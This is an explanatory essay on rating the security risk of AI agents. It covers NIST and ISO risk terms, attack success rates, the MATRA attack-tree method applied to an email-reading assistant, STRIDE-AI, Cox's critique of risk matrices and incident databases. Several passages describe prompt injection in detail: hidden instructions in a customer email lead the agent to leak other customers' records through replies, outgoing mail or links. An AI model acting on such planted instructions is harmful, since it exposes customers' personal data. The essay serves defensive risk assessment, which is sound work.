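# Rating the Security Risk of AI Systems When Attackers Adapt and Incident Rates Are Unknown

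## What a security risk rating is and what AI systems lack

A security risk rating is a level or number that combines the harm a successful attack would do (the impact) with the chance that such an attack happens within a stated period (the likelihood). Organisations use ratings to compare very different problems, such as a flaw in a payment page and a careless supplier, and to decide which gets money and staff first.

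Much of the common vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance federal agencies follow and private companies often borrow. According to NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, officials may use an assessment to choose security controls or suppliers, to authorise or refuse a system, or to change a business process until someone has dealt with a newly found weakness. For an AI product, these decisions become a queue of repairs, conditions on release (such as requiring a person to approve any reply that contains account data) and a manager's signature accepting the remaining risk. NIST adds that any assessment is valid only for a limited time, because systems and threats change.

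### One deployment and its terms

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to answer customer-service emails. The agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) with access to tools. It reads each email, looks up records in the customer database and sends a reply. No employee checks the replies before it sends them.

An asset is anything the retailer wants to protect, most obviously its customer records. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also counts users' trust and the integrity of instructions and of the agent's actions as assets, and warns that teams often under-protect the abstract ones. For example, an agent that promises an unauthorised refund has damaged an asset even if no customer records leak.

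A threat source is a person, group or condition that could cause the harm, and assessors describe it by access, skill and motive. The main threat source here is an outsider with an email account and a buyer for personal data. This person needs no special access because the inbox is open to the public by design. NIST's usage also covers errors, equipment failures and natural disasters, so a clerk who sets the database permissions too loosely is also a threat source.

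A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source can exploit, and the agent's most important one is inherent in language models. Conventional software handles incoming text as data, but Microsoft explains that a language model takes in conversation and instructions as a single stream, so a sentence in a customer's email can work as a command. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads, so that the system acts against its user or operator. For example, someone might write a complaint about a late parcel and add, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply.

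A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a customer might coax the agent into writing a phishing message. The same tricks of wording can work for both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Prompt injection is probably the greater worry for this retailer, because it can give an attacker access to the records. The terms for attacks on agents are still changing, and NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of these attacks for public comment in November 2026.

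Rating impact requires deciding whose harm counts. NIST lists identity theft and loss of personal information among harms to individuals, and legal sanctions, direct costs and lost reputation among harms to organisations. If a customer's home address is sent to a stranger, the retailer may only have to apologise, but the result could be catastrophic for a customer hiding from a violent former partner.

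The retailer can hire a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission, to find out how easily attacks on the agent succeed. The team usually reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested attacks, or of tested goals, that succeed. If the team sends 400 attack emails and 12 of them extract a record, the ASR per email is 3%. But suppose those emails were ten tries at each of 40 goals, and the team counts a goal as achieved if any try succeeds. This measure is called "ASR at k", where k is the number of tries per goal, in this case ten. The 12 successes could be spread over as few as two goals or as many as 12, so the reported rate could be anything from 5% to 30%.

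### Attempts, successes and the three-factor formula

An attack success rate (ASR) covers only part of the likelihood. In NIST's procedure, assessors estimate the chance that someone initiates the attack and the chance that it does harm once initiated, then combine the two. The first estimate always refers to a time frame, such as the next six months or the next year. An agent with an ASR of 0.1% that receives 10,000 attack emails a month can expect about ten successful attacks in that month, whereas an agent with an ASR of 3% suffers no losses if nobody attacks it.

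If n is the number of attempts in the period and p is the chance that any one of them succeeds, the expected number of successes is n × p. If the attempts are independent and p stays constant, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A thousand attempts a year at 0.1% each give one expected success and a 63% chance of at least one. Independence is a strong assumption, because an attacker who learns from each failure raises p for later attempts. Analysts therefore often count campaigns instead of attempts, where a campaign is all the attempts one attacker makes at one goal.

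Microsoft objects to multiplying impact by likelihood for systems at massive scale. A behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment, so the low figure is falsely reassuring. Microsoft recommends using impact to set the priority and likelihood to shape the response. The example is sound, but the problem comes from measuring likelihood per interaction. A rating needs the likelihood per period, which is close to 100% in such a deployment. Microsoft's advice is more persuasive for severe harms whose likelihood nobody can estimate.

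Analysts in US homeland security split risk along the same lines. *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience* describes their usage, in which risk is a function of the threats to an asset, its vulnerabilities to those threats and the potential consequences. Practitioners commonly write the function as a product:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, or R = T × V × C

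T is the expected number of attempts in the period, V is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and C is the average loss when one does. T × V is the likelihood, expressed as an expected number of successes, and C is the impact. With 1,000 attempts a year, a 0.1% chance of success and a loss of $20,000 per success (all invented figures), the retailer's risk is $20,000 a year. The formula treats T and V as separate quantities, which critics dispute when attackers choose their targets by weakness. NIST lets each organisation decide how to combine the factors.

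### What the general guidance asks for

The NIST guide dates from 2012 and is still the current edition. NIST lists no successor, and its log of changes to its risk management publications, which runs to mid-2026, shows no revision. The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 27005, is now in its fourth edition, published in October 2022 as *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022 Main Changes and Implications* identifies the "risk scenario" as a new central concept in that edition, meaning a sequence of events from an initial cause to an unwanted consequence. Assessors estimate each scenario's consequences and likelihood in the risk analysis stage, then compare the result with the organisation's criteria in the risk evaluation stage.

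NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary framework specifically for AI, now under revision. In July 2025 the White House asked for the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which affects how the framework defines risk. The definition is in the framework's opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), and has the same two parts, an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The framework lets organisations decide how much risk they will tolerate.

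MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has built on both NIST frameworks. In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) match threats specific to AI with security controls from NIST's catalogue, and discuss the residual risk that remains once the controls are in place. They are concerned that assessors trained on conventional IT will overlook these threats. *SAFE-AI* draws on ATLAS, MITRE's knowledge base of techniques that attackers have used, or researchers have demonstrated, against AI systems. A knowledge base like this can show the retailer that prompt injection by email is possible, but an assessor who follows any of these documents still has to find a figure for how often to expect it.

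### Levels and probabilities

Many assessors rate risk with a word instead of a number. "Low", "moderate" and "high" form an ordinal scale, which ranks risks without showing how far apart they are. With probabilities, 20% is twice 10%, and anyone can check a series of forecasts against what happened. NIST permits words, numbers and a hybrid in which numbers stand for the words. Its sample scales for how often a harmful event starts treat accidents and attacks differently.

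| Level | Score | Accident or error | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10 | more than 100 times a year | almost certain |
| High | 8 | 10 to 100 times a year | highly likely |
| Moderate | 5 | 1 to 10 times a year | somewhat likely |
| Low | 2 | less than once a year, more than once in 10 years | unlikely |
| Very low | 0 | less than once in 10 years | highly unlikely |

The accident column shows why arithmetic on the scores is unreliable. A score of 8 is four times a score of 2, but the frequencies they represent differ by a factor of at least ten and possibly a thousand. The attack column has no frequencies, so two assessors can both enter "somewhat likely" for the email agent, one with 5% in mind and the other with 50%, and the form will not show that they disagree. NIST notes in the guide that its "likelihood" is a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement.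 It warns that experts can reach very different results unless someone defines each level clearly or illustrates it with examples.

### Where likelihood ordinarily comes from

The frequencies in the accident column come from counting events and dividing by a known population. The result is a base rate, meaning how often an event has occurred per system and per period in a comparable population. An operator of 4,000 disk drives who replaces 12 failed ones in a year has a base rate of 0.3% per drive per year. Insurers do the same with claims, since they know how many policies they have sold. In software security, defenders likewise record which published flaws attackers go on to exploit, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of them. These records provide information about how often flaws are exploited, which a severity score like CVSS, the standard 0 to 10 rating of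 a software flaw, does not provide by itself.

NIST bases the likelihood of accidents on historical and empirical data, but typically bases the likelihood of attacks on the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. It still includes past attacks, successful and unsuccessful, among the inputs it recommends for rating a single system. *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience* gives reasons why the probability of deliberate attacks is hard to estimate: historical data are scarce, future threats may not resemble past ones, and intent and capability are difficult to judge from outside. The last two difficulties would remain even with excellent records, because they concern how attackers behave.

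### The missing count

Nobody can currently state the yearly rate of attacks on a given kind of AI agent, because both the number of attacks and the number of agents are unknown. Victims may not notice an injection that leaks one record, and those who notice need not report it, so public incident databases contain only the cases that come to light. Nobody knows how many companies run an email agent with access to customer records, either. The retailer's own history helps little, because six months without a known incident could mean that nobody tried, that 500 attempts failed, or that one succeeded and the agent's reply looked normal.

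*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the uncertainty about AI risk to the lack of historical data. It also notes that published estimates mostly measure what models can do, which is an input to a risk estimate but leaves out much about the attackers. A lack of recorded incidents is not evidence of safety either. NIST states more generally that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low.

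This gap can narrow. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is planning to update its incident-response guidance for AI and to examine what organisations should log, report and share. Better reporting would first improve the count of attacks, but someone would still have to count the exposed systems.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

Attackers, unlike failing disk drives, change their plans to avoid or overcome the safeguards they perceive. NIST calls this threat shifting. They can change their timing, target, resources or method. If the retailer installs a filter that strips hidden text from emails, an attacker might wait and study the replies, move on to a competitor's agent, pay for a more capable tool, or write the malicious instruction in plain sight as part of the complaint. NIST expects sophisticated attackers to tend towards the path of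 least resistance, but acknowledges that their responses are not always predictable.

Suppose the law required every company to log attacks on its email agents, and a regulator found that 200 of 10,000 agents had suffered a successful extraction in a year. That would supply the missing base rate for that year, 2%, but only for attacks on that year's defences. To decide whether its new filter makes the agent safe enough to release, the retailer needs values of T and V that do not exist yet, because they depend on what attackers do once they have encountered the filter.

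More data would still help somewhat, since records of earlier filters could show how quickly attackers got around them. Insurers can price burglary, even though burglars choose houses by their locks, because locks and habits change slowly compared with the term of a policy. The operator of an AI agent may replace the model or the filter several times a year, and each replacement gives attackers something new to respond to. Terrorism researchers have long faced the same difficulty. According to *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, the recurrent problem of decision analysis is the need to judge how likely other parties are to act.

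The same problem affects the retailer's own tests. A red team that checks the new filter with last year's attack emails is running a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks collected before anyone examined the defence. A low ASR in that test does not show how well an adaptive attacker would do, who observes the filter and rewrites the email until it passes.

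## Rating an AI agent with a risk matrix, step by step

A risk matrix is a table that gives a risk rating for each combination of likelihood and impact levels. Nearly all the work goes into choosing the two levels. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of choosing them for AI agents, adapted from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. The method, also called MATRA, has four stages: analysing the system, grading the impact, building attack trees and quantifying the risk.

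They demonstrate the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in a setting similar to the retailer's. A hypothetical developer runs an online booking platform alone, gives the agent instructions through the messaging app Telegram, and lets it read and answer customer-support emails. Without asking for confirmation, the agent can run commands on the developer's computer, browse the web, edit files, send messages and query the live customer database.

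### Mapping the system

The assessor first draws a data flow diagram from the design documents, source code and configuration. The diagram shows the programs, data stores and outside parties, the data that moves between them, and the trust boundaries, where data crosses from one level of trust to another. In the OpenClaw case, the developer can confine the agent's commands to a sandbox (an isolated environment), but the tool that sends messages runs outside it. The retailer's diagram would be simpler, with an inbox, a language model, a customer database and an outgoing mail server. Its most important trust boundary is between the inbox and the model, because anyone can send an email.

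The diagram also helps the assessor list the assets. Van hamme and colleagues find seven: the agent's credentials for other services, the messaging accounts, the developer's files, the agent's memory, the agent software itself, the customer database and the platform's users. They count the users as an asset because an attacker who controls the agent could write to them from an address they trust and ask for their passwords.

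Next, the assessor chooses the threat sources, keeping only those with a credible motive and a way to reach the system. Four remain in the OpenClaw case: a malicious customer with low technical capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider who plants instructions on web pages, and accidents, such as the agent misunderstanding a routine request. Van hamme and colleagues consider the customer the most realistic attacker, because any customer can reach the agent directly through support email.

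Once the assessor has selected the threat sources, "likelihood" in MATRA mostly means the chance that an attack works, which is V in the formula R = T × V × C. The assessor considers motive only when selecting the sources and, unlike in NIST's procedure, does not separately estimate the chance that someone starts an attack. An agent that receives ten attack emails a year can therefore get the same rating as one that receives 10,000.

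### Grading the impact

For each asset and threat source, the assessor asks the system's owner how badly the business would suffer if the threat source compromised the asset's confidentiality (who can read it), integrity (whether it is correct) or availability (whether it works when needed). The owner answers with one of three grades:

- **Low:** disruption, financial loss or harm to reputation is limited, and recovery is quick.
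- **Moderate:** the losses are noticeable, and recovery takes effort and extra resources.
- **High:** operations suffer major disruption, or the business suffers significant losses or harm to its reputation, and recovery is slow or impossible.

The assessor turns the answers into impact scenarios, each consisting of an asset, the property that an attacker or accident compromises, and the resulting harm. An example is "customer records leave the database". Eight of the nine scenarios in the OpenClaw assessment have a High impact, and the other, tampering with the agent's memory, has a Moderate impact. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on likelihood.

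MATRA's grades measure harm to the business, so the retailer could grade the leak of a single home address as Low, however dangerous it is for the customer. Assessors can avoid this by including harm to individuals in the scale. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) does this for a healthcare agent. Its five levels run from no clinical harm (1) to life-threatening harm or system-wide failure (5), and level 4 covers either serious harm to one patient or moderate harm to many. The retailer could add a similar criterion for serious harm to one customer.

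### Building the attack tree

An attack tree is a diagram that splits a harmful outcome into the objectives an attacker must reach and the ways of reaching each. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination, and any one of these is enough. Other steps must succeed together. To overhear the combination, the thief must listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

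Schneier assigns a cost to each step and works upwards. He uses the lowest cost where the thief has alternatives, and adds the costs where several steps are necessary. In his example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person better, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because hiring thugs to make threats is now cheaper. The tree is thus a simple model of how an attacker responds to a defence, provided the assessor has thought of the alternative.

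MATRA's trees have four layers. The impact scenario is at the top. Below it are the objectives, all of which an attacker must achieve, then the techniques for achieving each objective, and finally the vectors, which are specific routes through the system. The assessor finds techniques in public catalogues such as MITRE's ATLAS and uses the data flow diagram to work out where each could apply. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) similarly takes the impact from the top of the tree and the likelihood from how easily an attacker could exploit the steps below.

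In the customer-records scenario, a malicious customer wants other customers' personal data and booking records. The attacker must achieve two objectives. The first is to manipulate the agent, which a support email with hidden instructions can do. The second is to get the data out of the system, which could happen through a command that contacts an outside server, an outgoing email, or a Telegram reply containing a link or image that leads to the attacker's server. The whole attack can run while the agent handles a single email, leaving the developer no time to intervene.

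A tree includes only the attacks that someone has thought of. Schneier recommends passing it to another person to add more, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, but point out that the tree makes it easy to see which objectives and scenarios a new technique affects.

### From skill and controls to likelihood

The assessor makes two judgements about each vector. The first is "capability fit", which compares the attacker's technical capability with the skill the vector requires.

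| Attacker's capability | Low skill required | Moderate skill required | High skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |

The other judgement is the residual success likelihood, or the chance that the vector works despite the existing controls. If no control applies to the vector, the level is High. A second table combines the two judgements into a likelihood for the vector.

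| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

For example, the malicious customer has low capability, but writing an email with hidden instructions takes little skill, so the capability fit is High. No control reliably stops the agent from following such instructions, so the residual success likelihood is also High. The likelihood for this vector is therefore High.

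For each objective, the assessor then takes the highest likelihood among its vectors, because an attacker will choose the easiest route. The lowest of these values is the likelihood of the whole scenario, because the attack fails unless the attacker achieves every objective. The assessor uses this likelihood and the impact to look up the rating in the risk matrix.

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
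|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very high (9) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| Low | Very low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

### How controls change the rating

Van hamme and colleagues rate the customer-records scenario first in OpenClaw's default configuration, then with a sandbox that has no network access, and finally with further controls on what leaves the system. The impact is High in all three cases because leaking personal data has legal consequences.

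| Controls | Manipulating the agent | Getting the data out | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | Very high (9) |
| Network sandbox | High | High | Very high (9) |
| Restricted outgoing email and cleaned output as well | High | Low | Moderate (3) |

The sandbox stops the agent's commands from contacting outside servers, but the agent can still send emails and Telegram replies because the messaging tool runs outside the sandbox. So at least one way of getting the data out is still rated High. To close these routes, the developer limits outgoing emails to a list of approved recipients and removes or rewrites suspicious links in the agent's replies. The rating for getting the data out then drops to Low.

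Manipulating the agent stays rated High in all three configurations because the agent's job is to read customers' emails, and the developer can't block those emails without ending the service. The overall rating still falls because the attacker needs both objectives, and an agent that follows a hidden instruction but can't send the records anywhere hasn't leaked them. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that limiting what a manipulated agent can do is more effective than relying mainly on filters that try to detect the manipulation.

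The drop to 3 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker's address isn't on the list of approved recipients. This is doubtful when the attacker is a customer, because support staff, or an agent doing their job, must be able to answer customers. The problem is worse for the retailer, whose agent replies to everyone who writes in, so the reply itself can deliver the stolen data. A better control for the retailer would be a database account that lets the agent see only the records of the customer it is answering, with a separate check of that customer's identity.

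The other assumption is that getting the data out takes more than low skill, which makes the malicious customer's fit Moderate or lower. The result of 3 depends on this because a vector with a High fit never drops below Moderate in the table that combines fit with residual success, however good the controls. If someone published a ready-made attack that anyone could copy, the fit would become High, the scenario's likelihood would become Moderate and the rating would rise to 6, even with every control still in place. The only exception is a route that a control makes completely impossible, which no longer belongs in the tree.

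Other scenarios need different controls. A competitor could plant an instruction on a web page that makes the agent run a huge database query and bring down the booking platform. Van hamme and colleagues rate this risk 9 by default and 3 once the database limits the time and computing resources each query can use. The sandbox doesn't help because the agent needs access to the database to do its work.

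Accidents need no attacker. Suppose the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and it also cancels the paid ones. For accidents, the assessor replaces capability fit with the chance that the error occurs on its own, which is Moderate here and caps the result. With a High impact, the rating is 6, or 3 if the agent's database account is read-only. The impact is High only because MATRA gives each scenario the highest grade from any threat source, and deliberate damage to these records is High. The owner graded accidental damage as Moderate, and with that grade the initial rating would be 4.

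### Testing the highest-then-lowest rule

Rating an objective by its easiest route makes sense for costs, as in Schneier's safe, because a thief needs to pay for only one way in. It works less well for probabilities, because an attacker who fails on one route can often try another. Suppose an objective has five independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success. An attacker who tries them all has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of achieving the objective, but the rule gives 30%. MATRA likewise rates an objective Moderate whether it has one Moderate route or five.

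When an attack needs several objectives, the rule tends to overstate its likelihood because it takes the lowest value among them. Two independent objectives with a 30% chance each are both achieved only 9% of the time, but the rule gives 30%. The overall error depends on the shape of the tree. If each objective instead has five independent routes, each with a 30% chance, the rule still gives 30% but the actual likelihood is 69%.

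The 83% figure assumes that the five routes succeed or fail independently. If they all depend on the same filter and succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 30%. Routes through a single language model probably share some weaknesses, so the true chance may lie between 30% and 83%. An assessor who has only the words "Low", "Moderate" and "High" can't calculate that chance.

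Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact. They therefore add a second view of the tree, the "full attack surface", in which the assessor considers the total exposure across every feasible vector as well as the easiest route. In the OpenClaw case, this would show the benefit of the network sandbox, which closed one group of routes even though the rating stayed at 9. But they give no formula for adding up the routes, and say that this view only partly solves the problem. An assessor who can put rough probabilities on the routes could do the calculation above for two extremes, one where the routes are fully independent and one where they all succeed or fail together.

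Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare method has the same weakness. They score each risk by its most feasible path, so a risk with several feasible paths scores no higher than if it had only that one. They also record whether a path leads to the harm directly, through a side effect or only under unusual conditions, which helps the assessor judge how feasible the path is.

### Judging likelihood by ease of attack

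MATRA's levels are coarse, and many organisations prefer a 5 × 5 matrix. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) proposes one for generative AI, based on STRIDE, an older checklist of software threats. The score is a likelihood from 1 to 5 multiplied by an impact from 1 to 5. Scores of 20 or more are Critical, 12 to 19 High, 6 to 11 Medium, and 5 or less Low.

The likelihood scale measures how easy an attack is. A score of 1 means the attack takes significant resources and no public tools exist for it, as with secretly altering a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A score of 5 means automated tools exist and the attacker needs hardly any expertise, as with typing malicious instructions directly into a chatbot. The scale is practical because assessors can research how much effort an attack takes and which tools are available without any incident records. But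 it leaves out how many people want to attack the system, what they would gain and how often they would try. It also omits controls, which MATRA includes through residual success.

Leaving controls out of the likelihood scale causes a problem in the paper's own case study. Testers gave a chatbot that read customer emails a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, for a score of 20. They then cleaned the incoming documents and marked off the email text so that the model could distinguish it from its instructions. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%, and they reduced the likelihood to 2, for a score of 10. But the attack tools were just as public and took no more expertise to use, so the lower score makes sense only if the assessor also considers how well attacks work, which the scale's definition doesn't mention. A 15% success rate also may not be "unlikely" for an attacker who keeps trying,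 since ten independent attempts have about an 80% chance of at least one success.

The rating also depends on the thresholds. In the text of *STRIDE-AI*, a score of 20 is Critical, but the caption of its scoring matrix limits that label to scores above 20. Under the caption's rule, the untreated chatbot would be only High. An attack with catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 1 scores 5, which puts it in the same Low category as an easy attack with negligible impact. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement, and plan a study to see how far several assessors agree.

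Nagaraja and Bahsi also rate likelihood mainly by the difficulty of an attack, considering both its technical complexity and the knowledge of clinical procedures it requires. However, their top level can also apply to an attack already seen in the field, so recorded incidents play at least a small role in the rating.

### Cox's objections to risk matrices

A risk matrix can rank risks wrongly even when every level is correct. Cox (2008) shows this in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* by comparing the matrix's ratings with quantitative risk, which is likelihood multiplied by loss.

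Suppose the retailer measures likelihood from 0 to 1, and loss as a share of the worst loss it can imagine. It divides both scales into Low, Moderate and High at 1/3 and 2/3, gives the levels the values 1, 2 and 3, and scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood value by its loss value. Unauthorised refunds have a likelihood of 0.34 and a loss of 0.34. A leak of the entire customer database has a likelihood of 0.32 and a loss of 1.0.

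| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix score | Likelihood × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised refunds | 0.34 (Moderate) | 0.34 (Moderate) | 4 | 0.12 |
| Database leak | 0.32 (Low) | 1.0 (High) | 3 | 0.32 |

The retailer would deal with the refunds first, although the leak is almost three times as large a risk. MATRA's matrix contains the same numbers but labels both cells "Moderate". With the same dividing points, its labels can also rank risks in the wrong order. A risk with a likelihood of 0.34 and a loss of 0.68 would be "High", although the product of the two, 0.23, is smaller than the database leak's.

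This can happen with official standards too. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example in which Cox applies a US military standard to two fuel leaks. One loses an ounce five times an hour, and the other loses ten pounds once a week. The standard arguably gives both leaks the top frequency level, so the larger spill gets the higher rating. But the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

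Cox also finds that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. On the retailer's scale, likelihoods of 0.01 and 0.33 are both Low, although the second is 33 times the first.

The ranking can even be worse than random when likelihood and loss are negatively correlated, so that frequent events tend to be minor and rare events severe. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix divides both scales at 0.5, and each hazard's likelihood and loss add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.6 and a loss of 0.15 is "medium" because one value is high, and its risk is 0.09. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a loss of 0.35 is "low" because both values are low, but its risk is 0.14. Every "medium" hazard in this set has a lower risk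 than every "low" one. The risks of an email agent may well follow a similar pattern, with many small mistakes and a few serious leaks.

Better design can reduce these errors but not remove them, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains. Many combinations of likelihood and loss produce the same risk, such as 0.2 × 1.0 and 0.5 × 0.4. On a graph, these combinations form a downward-sloping curve. Because the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, the curve has to cut through cells, which then contain risks both larger and smaller than those on the curve.

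Cox proposes three conditions for a reasonable matrix. Every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom category. A small increase in likelihood and loss shouldn't move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top. Equal risks should get equal ratings, at least in the top and bottom categories. For a 3 × 3 matrix with three colours, only one arrangement meets all three conditions. The Low-likelihood row and the Low-impact column are green, the cell where both are High is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

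MATRA's matrix doesn't follow this pattern. It has five ratings instead of three, and it rates a Low likelihood with a High impact as Moderate, where Cox's conditions require the lowest category. The OpenClaw case falls in this cell once all the controls are in place. MATRA's choice is still defensible, because Cox's result assumes scales that run evenly from 0 to 1, and real losses seldom do. If a High loss is typically 100 times a Low one, an unlikely major leak deserves more attention than an unlikely nuisance. But then the values 1, 2 and 3 don't represent the sizes of the losses, so their product is only a label.

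People also tend to treat probabilities below about 5% as if they were zero, according to research reported in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011). This is a serious problem when attackers can try many times.

### When a matrix is good enough

Supporters of risk matrices mostly defend them as a practical aid. Julian Talbot (2018) argues that they help workshops produce results quickly and encourage discussion, which can be more useful than the rating itself. He also concedes that they can give misleading ratings when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. Van hamme and colleagues argue that their coarse scales limit the effect of subjective judgement, and note that a reviewer can check the rating at each node of the tree. A security manager who disagrees with the 9 for customer records can find the step they dispute, such as whether an outgoing email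 is an open route.

This defence is strongest when the assessor compares different controls for the same scenario. The impact then stays the same, so all the ratings lie in one column of the matrix, and a higher likelihood can never lead to a lower rating. Cox's reversals require two risks that differ in both likelihood and impact, so they can't affect the comparison between the default OpenClaw configuration and the fully controlled one. That comparison still depends on the levels and the combination rule, and coarse levels can hide a real improvement, as they did with the network sandbox.

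A matrix also works for comparing risks that are far apart, such as a likely and catastrophic leak and an unlikely typing error. It is much less reliable for ranking a long list of mixed risks or dividing a budget among them. Cox warns that a matrix's categories aren't enough to allocate resources effectively.

A shortage of data affects both matrices and quantitative models, since anyone who can justify "Moderate" must have some range of probabilities in mind. Wall and Krisper both make this point in rejecting the common argument that a lack of data forces people to use a matrix. Wall would have experts help build a quantitative model instead of choosing categories, and Krisper would have them estimate plausible ranges. Writing down "between 10% and 40%" takes little extra time and lets others see how uncertain the estimate is. It doesn't make the estimate more accurate, and for attacks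 on AI agents the range may be very wide.

The retailer could reasonably use MATRA to decide which controls to put on its email agent before release. If it then has to choose between preventing database leaks and preventing unauthorised refunds, it should put at least rough numbers on the likelihood and loss of each, because the two risks differ in both.

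## Estimating how often attacks will be tried without an incident record

To put a rough number on the likelihood of a database leak, the retailer first has to estimate how many attacks its email agent will receive in the next year, which is T in the formula R = T × V × C. No public source gives this figure, so assessors instead use incident databases, scores for the attacker, forecasts from conventional software security, expert judgement and the operator's own records. Some of these produce only a rank or a score, which an assessor can easily mistake for a number of attempts.

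### What an incident database counts

An incident database collects reports of things that went wrong. The AI Incident Database (AIID), for example, is a public collection of failures and misuse that draws largely on press coverage. The number of reports it holds about any type of attack depends on much more than the number of attempts:

reports = systems × attempts per system × share that succeed × share of successes noticed × share of those reported

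Suppose a database holds 40 reports from one year of data theft through email agents, 100,000 companies each run one such agent, and 1% of attempts succeed (all invented figures). If victims notice 20% of the thefts and report 5% of those, the 40 reports represent 4,000 thefts and 400,000 attempts, or four attempts per agent per year. If victims notice half and report half of those, the same 40 reports represent 160 thefts and 16,000 attempts, or about one attempt per agent every six years. These rates also depend on the number of agents, which the incident reports don't give. With a million agents, both rates would be ten times lower.

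Reporting is also selective. A chatbot that insults customers in public is likely to make the news, whereas the leak of a single record may never come to light. Legal duties to report help only with the events they cover. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) says this duty is not aimed at agents with too much power. A retailer whose own agent leaks a record would usually have nothing to report under it. The retailer might have to notify a data protection authority, but most such notifications stay confidential.

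Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. A single leak can appear in a dozen articles, a researcher's write-up and a vendor's security notice. The AIID groups press reports under one incident, but an assessor who counts the reports, or who merges several databases without matching their entries, will count the same leak repeatedly. One entry can also cover a campaign with thousands of victims, so the number of entries can differ from the number of attacks even after the assessor removes duplicates.

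An incident database is still good evidence that a type of attack happens and of how it unfolds. It can also show a trend if reporting habits stay roughly constant. It gives at best a lower bound on T, since T must include at least the attempts behind the genuine reports.

### CORTEX: from report counts to a likelihood score

In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) turn AIID counts directly into a likelihood score. They sort incidents by hand into 29 vulnerability groups and rank the groups by number of incidents. Groups in the top quarter get a likelihood of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and rare or emerging ones may get 1 or 2.

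Prompt injection has 42 incidents, the third-highest count, and leaks of personal information have 35, so both score 5. The retailer's agent therefore gets the top score for both the method of attack and its result. But every group in the top quarter scores 5, from toxic or misleading output, with 66 incidents, to demographic bias in training data, with 29, so groups whose counts differ by more than a factor of two get the same score.

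Because the likelihood score is based on rank, it also can't show whether attacks are common. If every group had ten times as many incidents next year, the scores would stay the same. About seven of the 29 groups will always score 5, even if incidents are rare in all 29. The score is also the same for every deployment, so an agent that reads public email starts with the same 5 as one that only employees can reach. Muhammad and colleagues adjust for public access later, with a separate environment modifier.

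Muhammad and colleagues write that they mapped each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of the groups, but the counts in their table add up to 624. If they left out about half of the incidents, the ranks depend on which ones they left out.

The later steps add precision that the counts can't support. CORTEX multiplies likelihood (L) by impact (I) and passes the product through the function U = 1 − e^(−k·L·I), where k controls how steeply the score rises. This function flattens out as the product grows, so it amplifies low risks more than high ones, which is the opposite of its stated purpose. With k = 4 and the product rescaled to run from 0 to 1, raising the product from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.25 to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 adds only 0.02. Without rescaling, almost any product of two scores from 1 to 5 gives a score close to 1.

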